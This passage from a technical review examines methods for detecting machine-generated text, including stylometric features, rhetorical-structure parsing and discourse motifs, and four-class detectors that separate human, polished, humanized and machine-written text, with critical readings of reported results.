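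Length is another possible giveaway. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, the human texts from Wikipedia and WikiHow were whole pages, while the generated texts stopped at 1,024 tokens. Word count was one of the moderately useful features. Dividing counts by length does not fully solve this, because some measures, such as the share of distinct words, change with text length.

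A document's subject can affect even its part-of-speech tags. A biography full of names and dates contains many proper nouns and numbers, whether a person or a machine wrote it. If most of the human texts are biographies and most of the machine texts are about chemistry, the classifier can separate the two groups by subject.

Researchers can prevent this by having people and models write about the same subjects, and by keeping all the texts on one subject in either the training data or the test data. Przystalski and colleagues did both. If one description of a band is in the training data and another is in the test data, the classifier may recognise the band. The Japanese study tested its classifier on each text after training it on all the others, so when the classifier classified one system's comment, it had usually been trained on other systems' comments under the same title.

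In a follow-up, *Detecting “large language models fingerprint” for Japanese texts generated by six LLMs*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier could identify which system had written a text. Each of the six systems, which included GPT-5, wrote one comment for each of 50 titles. The same method of testing now guarded against classification by subject matter. The remaining comments with the same title all came from other systems, so a classifier that relied on subject matter would tend to choose one of those. Using POS pairs alone, the classifier still identified the right system 97.3% of the time.

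Splitting the data by subject doesn't remove formatting differences. If every Llama 2 text has double spaces, the double spaces will be in both the training and the test data. The developer has to clean all the texts with the same program, cut them to similar lengths and test on data that somebody else collected. It also helps to train a second classifier only on whitespace, punctuation and length. If that classifier does well, the main result is suspect. SHAP values can also point to the problem if someone checks whether each top feature could plausibly reflect style rather than formatting.

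### A test on other people's data

Przystalski and colleagues also tried their method on the public benchmark AuTexTification. They trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, and tested on news and reviews by the same group of older models. The frequency features reached a macro-F1 of 0.54, little better than guessing. A simple baseline scored 0.66 and the best entry 0.81.

Ochab had also worked on that study. After its weak result, Ochab and colleagues assembled a much more varied training set of 563,571 human and machine texts from seven public datasets. They trained a classifier called StylOch on it and entered it in the 2025 PAN competition, where the task was to distinguish human from machine texts among essays, news and fiction. Some of the models were absent from the training data, and some texts were disguised.

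PAN ranked the entries by the average of five measures, on a scale from 0 to 1. StylOch scored 0.897, below the organisers' own baseline at 0.922 and well below the best entry at 0.989. The baseline used TF-IDF, a standard way of weighting words that gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. StylOch wrongly flagged 12.4% of the human texts and missed 15.0% of the machine ones. The figures were 10.6% and 9.3% for the baseline, and 0.6% and 1.8% for the best entry. (Przystalski and colleagues give an F1 of 0.823 for their method in this competition, while the StylOch paper lists 0.891.)

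The age of the training data may partly explain StylOch's final result. More than half of the training texts came from a single dataset whose newest model was GPT-3.5. Only 4% came from the competition's own training set, which included GPT-4.5 and o3-mini. StylOch had scored 0.976 on the part of that set reserved for validation, but this score was a poor guide to the final result.

### Cost and explanations

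Stylometric classifiers still have practical advantages. StylOch takes up less than 4 MB, and most of the computing goes into tagging and counting. A person can also examine the features, which matters in court. Mikros explains that US federal judges consider whether a method is testable and what its error rate is.

The explanations are less clear in practice than they sound. Named features are easier to understand, but classifiers using thousands of frequencies were more accurate in both the Wikipedia and the PAN experiments. The Wikipedia study found some obvious signs of GPT-4, such as overuse of "significant", "notable" and "despite", but in general no single feature dominated the verdicts on the GPT models. Explaining such a verdict therefore means listing many small contributions, which a student could hardly answer point by point. SHAP values also explain only how the classifier reached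 its verdict, not whether the verdict was right.

Another drawback is that these classifiers need labelled examples, which may not exist for a new model. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, tried to avoid this by using a distance measure borrowed from authorship research. They grouped Russian diary entries by how often particular trigrams appeared, without using labels for who had written them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the groups matched the true sources at about 0.70, against 0.28 for a fine-tuned classifier. But the method sorts a collection rather than classifying a single document, and someone still needs a few texts of known origin to decide which group is human.

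### Genre, prompt and language

How well a classifier trained on one kind of text works on another depends on how stable machine style is. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) studied this in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, using 16 models in English and Czech. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text and compared its continuation with the real one. They combined Biber's features into dimensions of style, one of which measures how narrative a text is, using features such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns.

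In English, most models shifted towards denser information and more explicit references, though they imitated narrative style well. These shared shifts allow a classifier to recognise text from a model it was not trained on, but their size varied with the genre. Milička and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's chat version differed from its text-completion version on the first two dimensions mainly in fiction, and hardly at all in press and academic texts. A classifier trained on fiction could therefore rely on a difference that is nearly absent from news.

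The prompt also affected style. When the researchers replaced their short instruction to GPT-3.5 with the long system prompt that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, the style of the model's English output became closer to that of the GPT-4 models than to that of its own earlier output. Changing the temperature had no systematic effect. The base version of Llama 3.1 imitated human writing best, with continuations about as close to the human ones as the two halves of a human text are to each other. This agrees with what Reinhart and colleagues found for Llama 3.

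The shifts were much larger in Czech, where the best model scored about as badly as the worst ones did in English. The scales differ somewhat because the Czech analysis has eight dimensions and the English one has six. Both measure the average shift in standard errors, which get smaller as the number of texts grows. If there are 400 texts, an average shift of 20 standard errors is only one standard deviation, and many individual human and machine texts would still overlap.

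Features designed for one genre can work on models that the detector wasn't trained on. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, Park, Yu and Kim (2026) used five such features, including the variety of line endings and the variation in line length. They trained a simple classifier on poems by humans and GPT-4o, then tested it on seven other models. The AUROC averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.73 for Llama 3.1 to 0.96 for GPT-5.2, although each test included only about 38 human poems. An older detector based on punctuation and spacing did better on one model, Qwen2, whose comma use was distinctive, but reached only 0.71 on GPT-5.2. Most of the five features would be useless for news articles, which have no deliberate line breaks.

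## Parsing rhetorical structure and counting its patterns

Most stylometric features describe what happens within a sentence, but a discourse tree also shows how sentences and paragraphs relate to one another. To turn these trees into numbers a classifier can use, Kim and colleagues converted each tree into a graph and counted small patterns in it.

### Building a tree by hand

Here is another invented news item, with the elementary discourse units (EDUs) numbered:

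> [1] The bridge reopened on Monday, [2] but few drivers used it [3] because the signs still pointed to the detour. [4] The council will replace them this week.

*In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026) gives language models instructions for RST analysis, with rules for cutting text into units adapted from guidelines by Stede, Taboada and Das. Every unit must contain a verb, so "on Monday" cannot stand alone. Coordinated clauses, adverbial clauses such as the one with "because", and relative clauses set off by commas each form a unit.

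The analyst then joins neighbours, starting with the closest pair. Unit 3 gives the reason for unit 2, so Cause joins them. Unit 2 is the nucleus, since it would make sense without the reason, and unit 3 is the satellite. Contrast joins unit 1 to this pair, and both sides are nuclei because neither supports the other. Elaboration joins unit 4, a satellite, to everything before it. Written as nested brackets, the tree is:

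Elaboration(Contrast(1, Cause(2, 3)), 4)

Another analyst might attach unit 4 to unit 3, since "them" refers to the signs. That gives Contrast(1, Cause(2, Elaboration(3, 4))), which has the same three relations in different places. This analysis is less convincing because it makes the council's plan part of the reason few drivers came, but an automatic parser could easily produce it.

Kim and colleagues used DMRST, a parser by Liu, Shi and Chen (2021). After marking the units, it works from the top down, choosing the best place to split the whole document in two and then splitting each part until only single units remain. At each split, a classifier labels the relation and identifies which side is the nucleus.

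### From a tree to a graph

In a hypergraph, an edge can join any number of nodes, rather than just two as in an ordinary graph. In a recursive hypergraph, an edge can also contain other edges. This suits RST, where relations can contain other relations. In the example, the Cause edge contains units 2 and 3, and the Contrast edge contains unit 1 and the Cause edge.

Standard programs for analysing networks need an ordinary graph, so Kim and colleagues turned every relation into a node of its own. Each relation then forms a triangle. Its corners are the two parts and the whole that they make up. One side carries the name of the relation, and the other two, labelled "hyp.", connect the parts to the whole. A text with n units produces n − 1 triangles and 2n − 1 nodes, so this one has three triangles and seven nodes:

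| Triangle | Corners | Steps from the root | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 1–3, 4, 1–4 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 1, 2–3, 1–3 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| Cause | 2, 3, 2–3 | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |

The root is the node for the whole text, 1–4.

A discourse motif is a small pattern of this kind that recurs across texts. Kim and colleagues found 69 types with three nodes, which differ in their relation, the direction of their edges and whether one side of the triangle is missing. Joining two of them at shared nodes gave 592 larger types, and adding a third gave 2,394 more. In the example, the Cause and Contrast triangles share the node 2–3 and together form a five-node pattern, and adding the remaining triangle makes a seven-node pattern.

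### Frequency, depth and rarity

Three measures turn the 3,055 types into features. For a single text, they are:

motif frequency = occurrences of the motif ÷ occurrences of all motifs

weighted average depth = motif frequency × average distance of the motif's nodes from the root

MF-IDF = motif frequency × ln((1 + number of texts) ÷ (1 + number of texts with the motif))

MF-IDF stands for "motif frequency-inverse document frequency" and adapts TF-IDF, which weights words by rarity, to motifs. If a motif accounts for 6 of the 40 motifs in a text, its frequency is 0.15. If 99 of 1,000 texts contain it, its rarity weight is ln(1001 ÷ 100), or about 2.30. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 0.35. A motif that occurs in all 1,000 texts has a rarity weight of ln(1), which is zero, so its score is zero however often it occurs.

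If the same motif is five steps from the root on average, its weighted average depth is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75. A motif that is two and a half times as common but averages only two steps from the root would also score 0.75. The measure combines how often a motif occurs with where it occurs, so a classifier also needs the frequency to separate the two.

Kim and colleagues used MF-IDF to compare human and machine texts and to choose motifs for the classifiers. They kept those that scored more than one standard deviation, which left 31 with three nodes, 96 made from two triangles or their variants, and 80 made from three. The classifiers receive the frequency and weighted average depth of each of these 207 motifs.

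These numbers rest on few observations. *Bridging Discourse Treebanks with a Unified Rhetorical Structure Parser* (Chistova, 2025) lists the sizes of the main collections of hand-parsed texts. Units in the two largest English collections average 9.4 and 7.3 tokens, so a 300-token text has between 32 and 41 units and at most about 40 relations. Many of the 207 motifs will therefore occur once or not at all.

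### What the motifs add to a detector

Kim and colleagues tested the features on two existing datasets. HC3 contains 24,000 pairs of human and ChatGPT answers to questions on subjects such as medicine and finance. DeepfakeTextDetect contains 448,000 texts from ten sources, including reviews, stories and news, and its machine-generated texts come from 27 models. The researchers used about 56% of DeepfakeTextDetect to reduce an imbalance between the classes, and trained one classifier for all ten sources.

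They tried the motifs in three kinds of classifier. A random forest received only the motifs. A graph attention network, a neural network that processes the tree itself, also received the text of each unit. The third was Longformer, the fine-tuned language model for long documents, which received the full text. The table shows F1 scores. Its last two columns are out-of-distribution tests, with subjects and models absent from the training data.

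| Classifier | HC3 | Deepfake, familiar | Deepfake, unseen | Unseen and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all 3,055 motifs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Random forest, 207 motifs | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Graph network | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Graph network with motifs | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Longformer | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Longformer with motifs | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

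Discourse motifs alone barely beat guessing, so they are not accurate enough for a detector to use without other features. When half the texts in a test belong to each class, a coin toss gives an F1 of 0.50, and assigning every text to the class being scored gives 0.67.

Combining the graph patterns with the words improves detection, most of all on unseen subjects and models, where the score rises from 0.74 to 0.82. Among the tests on unedited text, this is the one where Longformer is weakest. The result fits the idea that a classifier learns vocabulary that does not carry over to new subjects, while the relations between clauses carry over better. However, the experiment did not include simpler extra features, such as sentence lengths or plain counts of each relation, so it can't show that the graph patterns were necessary. It also left out predictability methods such as Fast-DetectGPT.

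Paraphrasing removed most of the advantage of adding motifs. Longformer's score fell from 0.82 to 0.62 with motifs and from 0.74 to 0.60 without them. Kim and colleagues describe the improvement on paraphrased text as significant, but their table gives only one score per classifier and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so the 0.02 difference could be chance. The random forest scored higher on paraphrased text than on the unedited version. This is hard to explain as robustness and may reflect a different mix of classes in the two tests.

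The extra work is moderate. Parsing the texts and extracting the features took about 9.5 hours on a workstation with a 32-core processor, compared with 14.5 hours for training Longformer.

### Ten-page stories

Most texts in these datasets have only 200 to 500 tokens, which leaves little room for structure that spans paragraphs. Kim and colleagues therefore built a third dataset, TenPageStories, from 20 stories published in November 2023 by Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. They removed one, three or five paragraphs at a time and had GPT-4 fill the gaps, continuing to about 8,000 tokens. In a constrained version, GPT-4 also received the first and last sentences of the missing passage.

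The classifiers had not trained on these stories. Their F1 scores were:

| Classifier | Gap of 1 paragraph | 3 | 5 | Constrained gap of 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Longformer with motifs | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The motifs raised the score in all six conditions, by between 0.12 and 0.26. These are the largest gains in the study, as one would expect if longer texts reveal more structure. But the scores are low because both classifiers labelled many human passages as machine-generated. Kim and colleagues call these errors false negatives, which implies that they were scoring detection of human text. If so, an F1 of 0.71 could mean that as many as 45% of the human passages were wrongly flagged. For anyone who wants to catch machine text without accusing people, these errors are false positives, and a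 rate that high would make the detector unusable.

One possible cause is the age of the stories. Public-domain fiction is often a century old, and the recent reviews and forum posts used to train the classifier contain little writing like it. With only 20 stories, a few unusual authors could also affect the result considerably.

### The relations that differ

Kim and colleagues also compared how often each motif appeared in human and machine texts. In DeepfakeTextDetect, machine texts tended to have more Background relations. Human texts had more Temporal relations in reviews and stories. They also had more Joint relations, which link parts of equal weight, in arguments and news summaries.

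In TenPageStories, the Temporal motif that was more common in human stories in the first dataset was instead more common in the machine passages, increasingly so as the gaps grew longer. Elaboration also increased in the machine text. Li, Sheng and colleagues, who use RST trees in their four-class detector, likewise associate Elaboration with machines, but they associate Temporal with people. A rule that treats many Temporal relations as a sign of a human author would therefore fail on some stories.

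The differences are also small. Across three-node motifs, the gap between machine and human scores had a mean of 0.00012 and a standard deviation of 0.0015. Gaps this small can show up in the average of thousands of texts, but they provide very little information about a single text with 40 relations.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether human texts branch more evenly than machine-generated ones. They measured the average number of steps between two nodes in each graph and found it higher for human texts than for machine texts in stories (7.62 against 6.54), reviews (7.81 against 6.85) and arguments (4.67 against 4.52). They took longer paths as a sign of even branching, but among texts of equal length, longer paths indicate less even branching. If a text has eight units and each new unit attaches to the end of a chain, the average distance is 3.1 steps, compared with 2.8 for a perfectly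 even tree. The two groups were not matched for length, so the human texts may have been more chain-like or just longer.

Length may also explain a result that seems to confirm the method. The number of selected three-node motifs in a text correlated at about 0.99 with the number of edges that most influenced the graph network. A longer text has more of both, so a high correlation is almost inevitable. The relation to style is more informative. Sentence-level formality correlated with the share of "hyp." edges at 0.39 in human texts and 0.08 in machine texts, although the program that scored formality was trained on single sentences and may be unreliable on whole documents.

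### Does the top of the tree survive paraphrasing?

A paraphrasing program usually rewrites one sentence at a time. It might turn unit 3 into "since the signs still directed traffic to the detour" or merge units 2 and 3 into one clause, "but the old signs kept most drivers away". Either change affects the bottom of the tree but preserves the contrast between the reopening and the empty bridge, as well as the council's promise. In a longer document, the relations between paragraphs should be even less likely to change, because a program that processes one sentence at a time cannot rearrange them.

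To test this, Kim and colleagues compared original documents with their paraphrases. They defined the upper part of each graph as everything within three steps of the root, and the lower part as the individual units and the nodes directly connected to them. They averaged the motif features separately over all the originals and all the paraphrases. The averages differed more in the lower part, in both frequency and depth.

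This only partly supports the expectation, because changes in individual documents can cancel out in an average. If paraphrasing adds a Contrast relation near the top of one document's tree and removes one from the same place in another's, the average stays the same even though both trees have changed. Comparing each document with its own paraphrase would have been a stricter test.

The division also stops working in short texts. In the four-unit example, every node is within three steps of the root and is also a unit or next to one, so the upper and lower parts contain the same nodes. A social media post of a few sentences has no protected upper region.

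Even a stable upper part helps a detector only if people and models build it differently. The F1 of 0.62 on paraphrased text suggests that whatever structure survives paraphrasing there is weak evidence of authorship, at least as the parser recovers it.

### How often the parser is wrong

Parsing accuracy matters because the motifs come from trees built by a parser. A standard test compares these trees with ones made by people. On the "full" score, a span counts as correct only if its boundaries, nucleus and relation are all right. Older papers scored parsers more generously. Liu and colleagues reported 88.2 for spans and 64.7 for relations on English news, but they gave the parser the correct units and counted each one as a span, so it could hardly get those spans wrong.

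*Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) used the stricter method and started from unsegmented text, as a detector must. Its best parser, a fine-tuned Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters, set a record of 55.1 on Wall Street Journal articles. Its versions of the DMRST design, updated with newer language models, scored between 48.6 and 52.5. So the parser used in the motif experiments probably got about half of the relations entirely right, even on text like its training data.

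The next table adds other kinds of text. The rows from Gessler and Zeldes are for the parser with the best full score in their study. The row from Chistova is for UniRST, a parser trained on 18 collections in 11 languages.

| Texts | Study | Unit boundaries | Spans | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | Gessler and Zeldes | 98.2 | 76.7 | 55.1 |
| English, 16 genres | Gessler and Zeldes | 94.7 | 72.3 | 46.5 |
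| English, 8 unusual genres | Chistova | 92.7 | 57.4 | 39.4 |
| Persian | Gessler and Zeldes | 94.2 | 62.6 | 34.9 |
| Chinese | Gessler and Zeldes | 87.2 | 60.6 | 31.8 |
| Basque | Gessler and Zeldes | 88.1 | 62.5 | 27.4 |
| German | Gessler and Zeldes | 91.1 | 55.9 | 18.2 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the collections use different sets of relations. UniRST reached 31.1 on German and 42.7 on Chinese, partly because it had fewer labels to choose from. A parser that Chistova trained only on English from several genres scored 47.4 on familiar genres and 38.6 on the unusual ones, which include poetry, legal documents and threat letters. UniRST does not cover Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

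Parsing becomes less accurate as spans get longer. Even when given the correct units, the largest DMRST version in the 2026 study found 94% of the spans with two units, 71% of those with five to eight, 59% of those with nine to sixteen and 33% of those with more than 32. The longest spans sit near the top of the tree, so the parser is least reliable there. Paraphrasing should leave this upper structure intact, but the parser may still miss it.

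Some of these errors occur because the text is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that parsers were approaching the performance of human annotators on English news, and the two trees for unit 4 show how careful readers can disagree.

### What an error does to the features

In the bridge item, a single parsing error can change several measurements. Each relation has a frequency of one third among the three complete triangles. If the parser labels the Contrast as an Elaboration, Elaboration rises to two thirds and Contrast drops to zero. If it misses the boundary before "because", the Cause triangle disappears and the other two relations rise to one half each. If it attaches unit 4 to unit 3, the frequencies stay the same, but the average depth of the Elaboration triangle rises from 0.67 to 2.67.

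Larger motifs are more likely to contain an error, and 176 of the 207 selected motifs come from joining two or three smaller ones. If every relation had an even chance of being right, independently of the others, a motif made from two relations would be right 25% of the time and one made from three 12.5%. Real errors cluster, so the exact figures will differ.

Random parsing errors blur the difference between human and machine texts and make the detector less accurate, but systematic errors can do more harm. Gessler and Zeldes found that parsers assign common labels too often, especially Elaboration, one of the relations that seemed to mark machine text. Parsers also place units more accurately when a connective such as "but" or "although" signals the relation. If a model uses more connectives than people do, the motifs may partly measure connectives, and a paraphrase that drops them could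 change the features without changing the argument.

Kim and colleagues suggested that current LLMs might provide a more robust parser, but the 2026 results offer limited support for this. Fine-tuned LLMs are better than the older type of parser at finding unit boundaries, but worse at building trees when the models are the same size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored only 28.2 on English news when given instructions and five examples but no special training.

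Anyone building such a detector should parse the training texts and the suspect texts with the same version of the same parser, since a new version would change the features. It is also worth checking a few dozen trees by hand in the relevant genre and language. For German posts, where the full score is between 18 and 31, this check may well show that the parses are too inaccurate for the project to continue.

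### Links between neighbouring sentences

A detector can avoid the top of the tree by looking only at neighbouring sentences. Li, Milling and colleagues (2024) did this with a model called DTransformer, described in *Discourse Features Enhance Detection of Document-Level Machine-Generated Content*. The model uses relations from the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a collection of texts in which people labelled how one stretch relates to another without building a tree.

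DTransformer splits a document into sentences. One network summarises the content of each sentence, and another, trained on the PDTB, gives each sentence after the first a code for its relation to the one before. A final network combines the summaries and codes to estimate whether the text is machine-generated. The bridge item would get one code, perhaps "Expansion.Level-of-detail", which would not capture the Contrast and Cause inside the first sentence.

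The researchers tested it mainly on machine rewrites of human texts. For paraLFQA, they ran about 2,000 human answers through the paraphrasing program DIPPER, set to change 40% of the words and all of the ordering. For paraWP, they had GPT-3.5 summarise human stories and then expand the summaries. They also edited a few paraWP texts by hand and used two existing datasets, Plagbench and the how-to articles in M4. The figures are accuracy scores, and guessing would score 0.50 on the balanced datasets.

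| Texts | DTransformer, PDTB 3.0 | DTransformer, PDTB 2.0 | GPTZero | Copyleaks | Winston AI | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraLFQA | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| paraWP | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Edited paraWP | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plagbench | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| M4 how-to | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

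The best evidence for discourse codes comes from paraLFQA, where every other detector performed at about chance level. Over five training runs, the PDTB 3.0 version averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.02. But DIPPER had reordered these texts as much as its settings allow, which disturbs the links between neighbouring sentences. The test therefore favours a detector that examines those links, and a paraphraser that keeps the sentences in order would disturb them less.

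DTransformer also had the advantage of training on part of each dataset, while the three commercial products were used without this training. The researchers also fine-tuned the RoBERTa baseline, but it still labelled most texts as human, which suggests that its training went wrong. The Plagbench test had only about 54 texts, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.61 is four or five texts. The scores on the edited stories are all multiples of 0.1, which would fit a test of about ten texts.

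To show that the codes mattered, Li, Milling and colleagues trained a different model on paraWP without them, and it reached only 0.49 to 0.53. From this they attribute most of DTransformer's accuracy to discourse features. But the two models differ in other ways, and GPTZero reached 0.95 on the same stories without any such training. Scrambling the codes inside DTransformer and measuring the drop in accuracy would have been more convincing.

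The codes contain errors too. In the researchers' example passage about levers, the network assigned "Contingency.Cause" to a sentence that opens with "But you have to know". They consider this intuitively accurate, though "but" normally signals a contrast. A wrong code affects only one link, unlike a wrong split near the top of an RST tree, which changes the position of everything below it.

### Links between recurring entities

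CoCo, a detector from 2022, works without named relations by linking mentions of the same people, places and things across a text, on the assumption that a coherent text returns to its subjects in a recognisable pattern. *AISPACE at SemEval-2024 task 8* (2024), a competition entry that reviews earlier detectors, explains that CoCo encodes coherence as a graph and adds it to the text's representation. CoCo then uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to place texts of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart. An adjusted training objective keeps easy examples from dominating training.

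Finding entities is simpler than parsing a tree, and it works across any distance, so a name in the first paragraph can connect to the last. But links can be missing or wrong. In the bridge item, "it" refers to the bridge and "them" to the signs, and a program that only matches words would miss both links. In an article about an old bridge and its replacement, the same program would treat the two bridges as one because they share a noun. It would also miss a link if paraphrasing replaced "bridge" with "crossing" in one sentence but not the next.

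## Telling a polished human draft from a disguised machine draft

Discourse features improved yes-or-no detectors somewhat, but they may be more useful for texts written partly by humans and partly by machines. A yes-or-no detector that relies on wording may flag a student who had an LLM polish an essay and clear one who ran an LLM's essay through a humanizer, a program sold for getting machine text past detectors. But as Li and colleagues explain, academic policies often accept polishing as legitimate help that needs no disclosure and prohibit humanizing because it helps students cheat.

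### Four classes and three policies

Asking separately who drafted a text and who chose its final wording gives four classes. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, built a benchmark called HART around them and matched them to three possible policies:

| Draft | Wording | Class | No AI at all | No machine drafts | No purely machine-made text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
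| Person | Person | Human-written | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Person | LLM | Polished | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| LLM | Person or tool | Humanized | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| LLM | LLM | Machine-generated | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The English part of HART starts from 4,000 human texts: student essays, introductions to computer science papers on arXiv, short stories and news articles. The researchers had LLMs polish each one and write a new text from the same title or prompt. They then humanized the new text in one of several ways, for 16,000 texts in all. The average length ranges from 148 words for news to 410 for the introductions.

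A ban on machine drafts is hard to enforce with detectors based on predictability. Fast-DetectGPT, an earlier method from the same group, reached an AUROC of 0.862 at identifying purely machine-made texts, but only 0.711 at separating machine drafts from human ones. Log-perplexity alone scored 0.473 on the second task, slightly worse than guessing.

### Do relations reveal the drafter?

Li and colleagues propose that a text's drafter leaves traces in the relations between clauses, while its editor leaves traces in the wording. To test this, they counted the relations in each HART text and compared the counts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts have the same proportions of every relation and 0 when they share none. Because a few relations dominate most texts, even quite different texts score high. For example, a text with five Elaborations and two Contrasts and one with only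 five Elaborations have a similarity of 25 ÷ (√29 × 5), or about 0.93.

| Texts compared | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human text and its polished version | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Human text and machine text | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Human text and humanized text | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Machine text and its humanized version | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Machine text and polished text | 0.89 | 0.09 |

The average similarities are in the hypothesized order, but their ranges overlap heavily. Within one standard deviation of the mean, a human text's similarity to its polished version ranges from 0.84 to 1.00, and its similarity to a machine text ranges from 0.72 to 0.96. Polished texts are on average only 0.03 closer to their own human drafts than to machine texts. They may be this close to machine texts partly because one of HART's two polishing prompts included an instruction to rearrange sentences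 and paragraphs.

The comparison also lacks a control, such as two people's texts written under the same title, which might score 0.84 too. A polished text keeps most of its draft's clauses, whereas the machine text shares only a title or prompt with the draft. The high similarity between draft and polished text therefore shows that editing leaves most of a text's structure in place, not that people's drafts share a structure.

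### How RACE classifies a text

Li and colleagues built the hypothesis into a detector called RACE, which works in four steps:

1. A parser by Chistova turns the text into an RST tree, using 18 kinds of relation.
2. Every unit and every relation becomes a node in a graph. RoBERTa turns each token into a list of numbers. A unit starts with the average of its tokens' numbers, and a relation with the average of all the units below it.
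3. In two rounds of message passing, each node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours.
4. A classifier takes the final numbers of the root, the node for the whole text, and gives a probability for each of the four classes.

The update in the third step is:

new state = f(own state × W₀ + sum of [neighbour's state × W for that relation ÷ scaling constant])

Each W is a table of learned weights, and f is a fixed non-linear function. Contrast and Elaboration have different weights, so a clause's effect on its neighbours depends on the relation. Rare relations have few training examples, so RACE builds all the weight tables from ten shared ones.

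Two rounds carry information only two steps through the graph. In the four-unit item about the reopened bridge, the root is the Elaboration, the Contrast is one step below it, and the Cause is two steps below it. The words of all four units reach the root through the averages, but the Cause label has no effect because it belongs to the links on the third step. If the graph links each relation only to its two immediate parts, as the description suggests, at most three relation labels can affect the verdict on a text of any length. These labels come from the top of the tree, where parsers make the most mistakes.

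### Results on HART

Li and colleagues retrained several earlier detectors for the four classes and compared them with RACE. The columns for the classes give the TPR at 1% FPR:

| Detector | AUROC | Human | Polished | Machine | Humanized | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.922 | 99.4% | 68.1% | 63.1% | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Longformer with motifs | 0.982 | 96.7% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.2% |
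| CoCo | 0.977 | 99.7% | 75.8% | 63.9% | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| RACE | 0.980 | 99.0% | 83.6% | 74.2% | 75.4% | 83.1% |

RACE has the best average, mainly because it recognises more of the polished and machine-generated texts. Kim and colleagues' method, Longformer with motifs, has a slightly higher AUROC, and CoCo, which links recurring entities, recognises more of the humanized texts. RACE's lead almost disappears at 5% FPR, where it scores 94.4%, compared with 94.1% for CoCo and 92.5% for RoBERTa.

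The 1% false-positive rate applies to each class against the other three combined. The test set has 202 humanized texts and 2,998 others, so the threshold for "humanized" allows about 30 mistakes. If all of these were polished human drafts, the detector would wrongly label 3.7% of such drafts as humanized, but if all were machine-generated texts, it would mislabel no polished drafts. Li and colleagues do not report how the mistakes were split among the classes.

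Removing the relation labels but keeping the rest of the graph lowered the average to 79.0%, with a standard deviation of about three points between training runs. Removing message passing gave 80.2%. The labelled graph therefore seems to add about three points beyond what the words provide. Contrastive learning, a training technique unrelated to discourse, adds about as much, since RACE scored 79.7% without it.

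Replacing Chistova's parser with DMRST lowered the result only slightly, from 83.1% to 82.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the gain does not depend on one parser. But DMRST makes many mistakes even on news, so the small change could also mean that most details of the tree make little difference.

Another weakness of the main test was that it divided the 16,000 texts at random, so a human essay could be in the training data while its polished version was in the test. In an appendix, the researchers kept all versions of a text together. With this split, RACE averaged 81.9%, plain RoBERTa 78.6%, CoCo 71.5% and Longformer with motifs 62.8%. RACE still did best on polished texts, with 86.3% against RoBERTa's 72.6%, but RoBERTa found more of the humanized ones. RoBERTa also had the highest AUROC of the four, 0.984, and RACE had the lowest, 0.966.

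### Separate questions for draft and wording

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the division between draft and wording more directly in *D2C-Routing*. Their detector has two branches, which both receive RoBERTa's representation of the text in addition to their own features. The content branch uses recurring people and things, along with RST relations and motifs, and is trained to predict whether a machine drafted the text. The expression branch uses word choice, connectives, part-of-speech patterns and surface features such as repetition, and is trained to predict whether a machine worded it. A final layer weights the two branches and assigns the text to one of the four classes.

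They reconstructed the four classes from HART's files and reran RACE on their own split, since the exact division used in the RACE paper was not public:

| Detector | Average TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, text only | 76.7% |
| RoBERTa with all the features in one list | 79.2% |
| RACE, rerun | 79.5% |
| D2C-Routing, one shared RoBERTa | 81.1% |
| Five text-only RoBERTas combined | 82.4% |
| D2C-Routing, one RoBERTa per branch | 84.4% |
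| Three D2C-Routing models combined | 86.0% |

The combined system beats the RACE rerun by 6.5 points, but it is also much larger. Five text-only classifiers have about as many parameters in total and come within 3.6 points of it.

Training the detector on two separate questions helps. Without this, the score of the version with one shared RoBERTa fell from 81.1% to 78.0%. But which features went to which branch made little difference. The detector scored 80.8% with the features swapped and 80.3% with a random assignment, both within the variation between training runs. If relations mainly revealed the drafter and wording mainly revealed the editor, swapping them should have lowered the score.

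Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each group of features, without giving them the text itself. The scores are AUROCs:

| Features | Did a machine draft it? | Did a machine word it? |
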